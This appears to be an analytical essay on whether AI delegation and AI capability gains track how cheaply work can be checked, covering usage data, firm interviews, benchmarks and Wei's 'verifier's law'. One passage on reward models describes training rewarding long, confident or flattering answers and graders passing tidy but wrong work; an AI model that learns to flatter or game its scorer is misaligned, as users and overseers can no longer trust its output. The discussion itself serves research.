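Catalini and colleagues claim in their introduction that early adoption clustered where people could check results in seconds, as with chat, but they give no data for this there. Murray's article about their paper, *Seeing real value from AI*, adds summaries as another example. Summaries fit the claim badly, because a reader has to read the original to confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important. Chat is a doubtful example too, since a reader can see at once whether an answer is fluent but not whether it is true.

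### What people bring to AI systems

In July 2026, 22% of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), from the MIT Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future, found that about half of American workers reported using it in January. These figures measure adoption but provide little information about delegation, because a firm whose staff ask a chatbot for synonyms may count the same as one whose agents process every invoice.

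Anthropic's Economic Index matches samples of conversations with Claude to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a sample of 1.9 million queries from 4 to 11 August 2025. About half came from the consumer versions of Claude and half from the programming interface (API), which companies use to send requests from their own software.

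Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), even if they then ask for changes ("make it more casual"). It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, works on the task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work. In the August sample, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai, the consumer service. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives about 70% and 40% for the same data, perhaps because it uses a different method for conversations that fit neither label.

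According to Anthropic's January report, the top ten tasks, most of them related to coding, made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. From 5 to 12 February 2026, the top ten made up 19%, and Anthropic says coding was still moving from Claude.ai to more automated work through the API. Augmentation on Claude.ai barely changed, going from 52% to 53%.

In June, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Written work accounted for about a third in total, and code for about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code and the API, so software's lead depends partly on which products are counted.

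Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* covers more than 100,000 chats with its Copilot assistant. It classes 49% as "cognitive work", such as analysing information and solving problems, and 17% as producing work. Analysis is often slow to check, but someone who asks Copilot to help with an analysis may still do most of it themselves.

### Why "automation" doesn't mean cheap checking

Anthropic's labels describe how people asked for the work, not how they checked it. "Translate this document" counts as automation whether the user then compares every sentence with the original or sends the translation unread. A request to make an email sound more casual also counts as automation, even though the user has clearly read the draft. A high automation share could therefore reflect quick checks, thorough checks or no checks.

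The automated share of API traffic is especially hard to interpret. A firm that sends thousands of similar requests can build a check once and reuse it, which would fit the argument about checking costs. But programs rarely reply to the model's output, so their requests will usually look like automation however well the firm checks the results. The share also depends on how workflows are classified, and PPC Land attributes its sharp fall by February 2026 to a change in that classification.

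Anthropic's June report also scores how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations score lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations score highest. The score mostly reflects how much the request leaves open, and a sum has only one right answer. The low scores for calculations therefore don't count much against the argument, even though many calculations are quick to check.

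Delegation can vary a great deal between products while V/H stays the same. The median blog post written in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median one written in Claude Code took a single prompt. A blog post takes about as long to read either way. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the gap remained when the same model did the work. However, the products may have different kinds of users, and some users may do their checking and editing in another program.

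### What firms say about checking

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) studies the obstacles directly, through 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. In Inc. Russia's summary of the results, which covers about 300 uses, the most common problem was the amount of AI output that people had to check, with 49 mentions. Staff resistance had 43, the need for expert review and testing had 42, and regulation had four.

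Yet checking had cancelled out the time saved in only 5% of the uses, or about 15 cases. Over half of the uses had increased the amount or quality of work. Checking therefore seems to reduce the gains often but rarely eliminate them, at least among firms that still use Claude. The sample includes only Anthropic's customers, so it would leave out any firm that gave up on Claude because checking took too long.

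Managers at one company hoped automation would let them avoid 90% of the hiring they had planned for staff who process requests. Employees still spent more than ten minutes checking each automated request, although two minutes was enough. If a request had taken 15 minutes by hand, the firm would have saved 13 minutes with the short check and less than five with the long one. Inc. Russia links the long checks to fear of layoffs. Verification cost (V) can therefore depend on what the checker stands to lose, as well as on the task.

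AI agents at Anthropic produce more than staff can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents. Output per person has risen in code, sales and contracts, but these measures don't show how many errors got through.

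In an earlier survey, most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, although they used Claude in about 60% of it. They supervised most of the rest, especially when the stakes were high. These results fit the argument well, but they are self-reported by employees of the company that makes Claude.

### Studies that come close to a test

Nobody seems to have scored tasks by V/H and compared the scores with use. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) come closest in *Who Delegates to AI?*, for which they collected about 888,000 skill files from GitHub. A skill file contains written instructions for an agent doing a particular kind of task, so it shows that somebody chose to delegate that task. They measured how closely the wording of each file matched O\*NET's tasks and averaged the results for each of 748 occupations.

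They then compared their index with three others. A rank correlation of 1 means two indices put the occupations in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| How feasible it is to train AI on the occupation's tasks | 0.56 |
| How much AI software could speed up the tasks | 0.47 |
| How much people use Claude for them | 0.26 |

The index in the top row comes from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026). They had an AI model score 17,951 tasks on eight features, including how reliably somebody can verify the result. So people share more agent instructions for occupations that score well on an index that includes verifiability.

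But this is weak evidence about checking costs. Verification makes up only an eighth of the index, and most of the eight features rise and fall together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. The score also measures whether a result can serve as a training signal, not how long a person takes to check it.

Physical tasks may also inflate the correlation. The training index gives a score of zero to these tasks, which are 44% of the total, and few people write agent instructions for them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index has a correlation of 0.91 with a widely used measure of AI exposure across all tasks, but only 0.38 when physical tasks are excluded. Lee and colleagues' correlation of 0.56 might also be lower without them.

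Management analysts rank third in Lee and colleagues' index, above software developers, though their advice is among the hardest kinds of work to check. They may rank this high only because the wording of their tasks resembles that of many skill files. A shared skill file also doesn't show how often people run it or whether they check the results.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two AI models rate how much of each O\*NET task an agent could take over. They estimate that people could hand over 35.2% of working time worldwide at least in part, but only 2.5% in full. Their index correlates at 0.69 with observed AI use across occupations. They record barriers such as legal accountability, but not checking time. A task counts as only partly delegable if a person must review and correct the result, so their ratings can't separate what an agent is able to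 do from what people have to check.

### The regression nobody has run

A direct test would estimate something like this across several hundred tasks:

share delegated = a + b(V/H) + c·p + d·(cost of an escaped error/H) + other factors.

If the argument is right, b should be negative. The other factors would include whether the work is digital, how many programmers do it and how much public training material exists.

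OpenAI's GDPval researchers have already timed both the work and the review for 220 tasks. They would still need to match those tasks to usage records, have experts judge which drafts were usable, and estimate what a missed error costs in each case. They should also measure checking time before looking at use, because popular tasks attract better checking tools. Otherwise, heavy use could be lowering the ratio of checking time to working time (V/H), rather than a low V/H leading to heavy use.

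V/H might also matter less to delegation as agents improve. A higher p allows a longer check, so with a very good agent few tasks would be over the limit, and V/H would barely predict whether people delegate. It would still affect how much time they save.

An experiment would be more convincing than a regression. A firm could give a randomly chosen half of its staff a tool that makes checking faster, such as links from each extracted figure to its source, while everyone uses the same model. If the staff with the tool delegate more, the difference can't come from AI ability, training data or the type of person who uses AI.

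### Why software leads

Software is the argument's best example, but it has other advantages besides tests.

**Firms may use AI where it is most capable.** *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the growth in AI's reach into each occupation since before generative AI alone explains half of the variation in reported adoption between occupations. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that computing and mathematical tasks dominate API use, even though they cost businesses over 50% more per task than sales tasks. Its researchers think firms choose tasks where the model is capable and the work is valuable. They may be right, but neither result rules out checking costs as a factor, because AI could be most capable on the tasks that are easiest to check.

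**The work is digital.** An agent can open, change and run a program without new equipment. This explains why AI use is higher in software than in dentistry, but not why it is higher in software than in other office work.

**Developers adopt early.** People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, roughly their share of Claude use, but hold 4% of US jobs. Managers adopt early too. They made up 23% of respondents and hold 7% of US jobs, yet only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other things. The effort of checking management work could explain that, but so could AI being bad at it, since many respondents said AI lacks the judgement that management needs.

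AI models have plenty of both code and ordinary prose to learn from, so the amount of training data can't by itself explain why agents became widely used in programming before report writing. Training that relies on automatic scoring could explain more of the difference.

A study of researchers' use of Claude avoids part of the early-adopter problem by comparing tasks within one profession. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of 207,049 sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, but only about 27.6% of researchers' time. Scientists said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Checking costs may explain this pattern, because a researcher can rerun an analysis but may need years to find out whether an idea is right. Other explanations are possible, since gathering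 data often requires laboratory work and AI may be better at analysis.

### Health questions, advice and writing

People also use AI heavily for things they can't easily check. On weekends, Claude users ask more medical questions and look for more emotional support and investment advice. US tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

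Low stakes explain some of this kind of use. More than 80% of conversations that produce recipes, creative writing or guidance are personal, and a dull poem does no harm. But low stakes can't explain why people ask AI medical, tax or investment questions.

A better explanation for those cases is that the person can't do the task and the alternative takes a lot of time or money. Suppose someone with a rash can see a doctor, which takes three hours including travel, or ask an AI system, which takes five minutes. If the AI system is wrong one time in ten and the doctor never is, asking the AI system is better on average as long as a wrong answer does less harm than losing about 29 hours. That is probably true of most rashes but not of skin cancer, and the person can't tell which one they have.

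The weekend pattern fits this, because many surgeries are closed, so the alternative takes longer. But people also have more free time at weekends, which could explain the rise just as well. Some may be preparing for an appointment instead of replacing one, in which case they haven't delegated the decision.

How much work it takes to check AI writing depends on where the facts come from. Someone who supplies the facts for an email can check in a minute whether the draft says what they meant. Checking takes more work when the AI system supplies the facts. An economist told Anthropic's interviewers that AI "generally writes well", but that they couldn't rely on it not to make things up in the core of a funding application.

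### Whether any pattern of use could refute the argument

These explanations are reasonable one at a time, but together they can account for any result:

| | People delegate the task | People don't delegate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | As predicted | The agent isn't good enough yet |
| **Expensive to check** | Errors are harmless, the person can't do the task, or they skip the check | As predicted |

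Anyone who picks the reasons for a usage pattern after seeing the data can always make them fit. This isn't a problem for the arithmetic of the break-even condition, which only adds up hours. The condition can mislead if someone leaves out hours, such as the time a colleague spends dealing with errors, but usage data can't refute it.

Delegating work can be worthwhile even when checking it doesn't take much less effort than doing it, as with the list of product names and the letter in a foreign language.

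Researchers could also refute the claim that checking costs explain which tasks people delegate, but only if they specify the exceptions in advance. They could ask people how much a wrong answer would harm them and how else they would get the task done, then predict use before looking at it. Among tasks that are hard to check, use should fall as errors become more harmful. If it doesn't, low stakes don't explain why people delegate those tasks. And if people delegate no more when they can check the same model's work much faster, checking costs weren't limiting how much they delegated.

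## Whether AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check

Easy checking could also encourage delegation by making AI systems better at the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, easy checking lowers V and, through training, also raises p, the chance of an acceptable draft.

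Wei breaks "easy to verify" into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which answers are good.
- Speed: checking an answer takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a checker can handle many answers at once.
- Low noise: the score closely tracks how good the answer is.
- Graded reward: the score ranks answers to the same problem from better to worse.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones has all five properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked on such problems. A new diet is much slower to check, because it takes years to find out whether the diet is healthy.

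The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument that November, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He asks how far an AI system can "practice" a task. To practise, it must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get a score for each.

### How a checker trains a model

The link between checking and ability is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error:

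1. The model attempts a problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt.
3. A training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts.
4. The adjusted model tries more problems.

Suppose a model has two ways of solving some kind of problem. A careful method works 60% of the time and a quick one 40%, and the model uses the careful method in a share θ of its attempts. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the average push towards the careful method is proportional to

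θ(1 − θ)(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the average scores of the careful and quick methods. If θ is 0.5 and the checker is perfect, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

If the checker gives the wrong verdict at random 40% of the time, the careful method scores 52% on average and the quick one 48%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. Distinguishing the smaller gap from chance takes about 25 times as many attempts as it would with an error-free checker. If the checker is wrong only 10% of the time, it takes about 1.6 times as many.

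Checking errors do more damage when they all favour the same kind of answer. If the checker passes 70% of the quick answers because they look tidy, training pushes the model towards the quick method, and extra attempts only speed up that shift.

Slow checking limits how many attempts can be scored. A thousand computers that each check one attempt per second can score 86.4 million a day, while a thousand experts working eight hours can score about 4,400 if each review takes 109 minutes, the average in GDPval.

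### Easy to check but still hard to learn

The law leaves out how often the model finds the better method. If the model almost never finds it, θ in the same formula is close to zero, and so is the push. At θ = 0.001, the push is 250 times weaker than at θ = 0.5, even with a perfect checker.

Keles noticed a related problem with his slogan, "Verifiability is the Limit". Checking whether two numbers are the prime factors of a third is easy, but a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so he revised the slogan to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit".

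Whether a checker can show progress also depends on how good the model already is. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, successive OpenAI models tried to reproduce an experiment. Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded pass or fail, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. According to the post, the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic scoring in 2023 because the attempts were all so bad that a checker could hardly have told them apart.

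Even with a nearly perfect checker, AI systems can fail at most of the mathematics problems they are given. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, with a budget of $300 per problem, and used the proof-checking program Lean to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four scored zero.

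This doesn't strictly refute Wei, because he limits the law to tasks that are possible to solve, and some of these problems may be far beyond current methods. But if "possible" means "AI has managed it", no result could count against the law. The set is also a deliberately hard test, because it contains only problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen partly for their difficulty, and so excludes any that AI had already solved.

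### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The most striking evidence for the law comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Experts may need days or weeks to solve one of its problems, but a program can check the answer immediately.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
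| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese article that also reports that Astra later solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the benchmark saturated. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting question, gives a slightly higher best score on launch day, 6.25%. The scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

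According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored 62% on the original set, so the errors can't explain a score of 5%. They do show that easily scored benchmarks can have unreliable graders. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found a fault in the grader for one problem in January 2026, and that after the fix, GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 were found to have solved that problem. Epoch had also given models ten times as much text to work with in November 2025, which may have raised later scores.

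Leaked answers are another possible explanation, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to some of its problems. The one comparison available doesn't support this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those Epoch had held back, though the difference could be due to chance.

Progress looks slower elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed about a fifth fewer tasks and worked nearly twice as fast. But OSWorld's tasks can be scored too, so this isn't a clean comparison between checkable and uncheckable work.

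AI can also progress unevenly across two checkable fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability and 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap would fit the law, since tests for code are noisier than answer keys, but it is small enough to need no special explanation.

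Percentages from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. If all the problems in a set are about equally hard, scores jump from near zero to near 100% once models reach that level. If the difficulty varies widely, the same improvement raises scores gradually. The rise in FrontierMath scores is large, but its speed partly reflects the choice of problems.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

The writer Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, accepts much of Wei's argument. He expects AI to surpass people in "highly verifiable" fields such as formal mathematics, where software can generate and check unlimited practice material. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that real research is a long way behind. Agents there finished, without help, 86% of the tasks that take a person under 15 minutes. They completed tasks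 of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and July's results were similar to those for the first seven months of the year.

In newer data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, still estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Both accounts can be right. Agents reach 80% success only on short tasks, so that length can barely change while success on much longer tasks doubles.

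The breakdown by type of work doesn't fit the law well. The remaining figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The last column below is a rough judgement, not OpenAI's.

| Type of work | Finished without help | Could a program score it? |
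|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Partly |
| Communication | 69% | Hardly |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Mostly |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Mostly |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Partly |
| Writing inference code | 25% | Mostly |

This order is nearly the reverse of what the law would suggest. The tasks aren't equally hard, though. Answering a technical question can take minutes, while writing inference code for a large system may take days. The categories also overlap. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

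The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics. In an argument quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he says both fields reward persistence in finding the many easy discoveries people have missed. Whether persistence works in AI research probably depends on how much of that research can be scored. Agents with benchmarks to aim at beat experienced safety researchers, but experts rejected the papers that agents wrote without them.

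### What benchmarks leave out

Wei supports his law by noting that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. So most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if verifiability had no effect on progress.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of work, half of them easy to score, and AI has mastered 60% of each half. Researchers have built benchmarks for 40 of the easy-to-score kinds and 5 of the hard-to-score ones. AI has mastered 27 of these benchmarks, and 24 of them are easy to score. That looks like strong support for the law that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, although ease of scoring made no difference. Comparing the share of benchmarks mastered in each group avoids this mistake, but somebody has to pay to judge the work that is hard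 to score.

Naam similarly complains that mechanical scoring steers benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. He calculates that the task length predicted from benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI sees internally. Part of that gap arises because METR measures the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three times. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI.

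GDPval is a useful comparison because experts judge the documents and spreadsheets that models produce. The models' success rate on it roughly doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a follow-up with longer assignments. So models have also improved quickly at work that no simple program can score. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to this work, or developers may have found other ways to train for it.

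### Training on human and AI judgement

Developers have trained models without an objective check for years. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* describes the usual method, in which people judge a limited number of answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and this "reward model" then scores as many answers as the training needs. Models became much better at conversation this way. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with such feedback, to those from a GPT-3 model with over a hundred times as many parameters.

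A reward model gives graded scores quickly and at scale, but those scores aren't an objective measure of truth. Its errors aren't random, because it can repeatedly give higher scores to answers that are long, confident or flattering, and training then pushes towards those qualities. Researchers can score persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation, but a model that learns to change minds hasn't necessarily learned to tell the truth.

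A rubric makes such errors less likely by replacing "Is this good?" with narrower questions that an AI judge can answer one at a time. Suppose a rubric has 14 requirements, and one draft meets 8 while another meets 5. A pass/fail check rejects both, so the model learns nothing from them. A judge using the rubric still ranks the better draft higher roughly nine times in ten, even if it gets each requirement wrong 10% of the time. Kim also suggests giving the judge material that people would use, such as an expert's solution.

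IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark where work must meet every requirement in a detailed brief and an invented citation scores zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. That gap doesn't show how much rubric training helped, since the newer model may simply be more capable.

Rubrics narrow the gap between checkable and uncheckable work, but people have to write them. At the 40 hours per task that Cognition's benchmark took, 1,000 training tasks would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years. AI agents could take over some of this, but when OpenAI's agents build training and evaluation environments, they finish only 29% of their tasks without help. Training on a rubric also does nothing to improve qualities its author forgot to include, such as whether the advice in a legal memo suits the client.

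### Physical tasks and slow scores

Household chores have proved harder for AI than competition mathematics, even though anyone can see whether a robot has cleared a table. If each attempt takes five minutes, including the time someone needs to put the dishes back, a thousand robots make 288,000 attempts a day, 1/300 as many as the thousand computers in the earlier example. Wei attributes faster progress in the digital world to the speed of iteration. Physical tasks are therefore a problem for the slogan, but they are consistent with his five properties, which include speed and scale.

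Running a shop is similar. 80,000 Hours mentions a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Profit is an objective measure, but it takes weeks to show, and a rainy month can hide good management.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things, and that simulations can't fill the gap. One reason it gives is that an AI researcher can't judge success on a task it doesn't yet understand.

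### Better models or cheaper review

Easy checking can raise the agent's success rate p through training and lower V, the time the user spends checking the result. Suppose two tasks each take an hour by hand and five minutes to specify. Task A takes 10 minutes to check and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Task B takes 40 minutes to check and the agent succeeds 50% of the time. If the user redoes failed work by hand, delegating A saves 33 minutes on average and delegating B loses 15. Faster checking accounts for 30 minutes of the 48-minute difference, and the higher success rate accounts for 18. Usage data would show only that people delegate A and not B, without separating the two effects.

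The two effects also reinforce each other. Programmers wrote tests for their own reasons, and AI developers could then train models on tasks that came with those tests. Better models attracted more users, who had more reason to write tests and build review tools, which gave developers more to train on. After a few rounds, a field has both good agents and easy review, and comparing it with other fields can't show which came first.

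An answer can be easy to check in training but hard for the user to check if the training has an answer key that the user lacks. Kim's example is competition mathematics, where checking an answer without the key is nearly as hard as solving the problem.

| | Cheap for the user to check | Expensive for the user to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to score in training** | Code with tests, formal proofs | Forecasts, maths answers without the key |
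| **Hard to score in training** | An email based on the user's own facts | Business strategy, hiring |

AI systems are now good at forecasting, although nobody can check a new forecast on the day it is made. This suggests that the training effect can work without quick review. Emails, which their senders can check quickly, suggest that quick review also matters by itself. Both examples are imperfect evidence, because AI developers also train on people's judgements of writing, and forecasting benefits from general improvements in the models.

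To measure how automatic checking during training affects a model's skill in a particular field, a developer could train two copies of the model, only one of them with an automatic checker for that field. Experts would then judge both copies on new work in the field without knowing which copy produced it. Giving some of a firm's staff a faster checking tool would measure only the effect of faster review.
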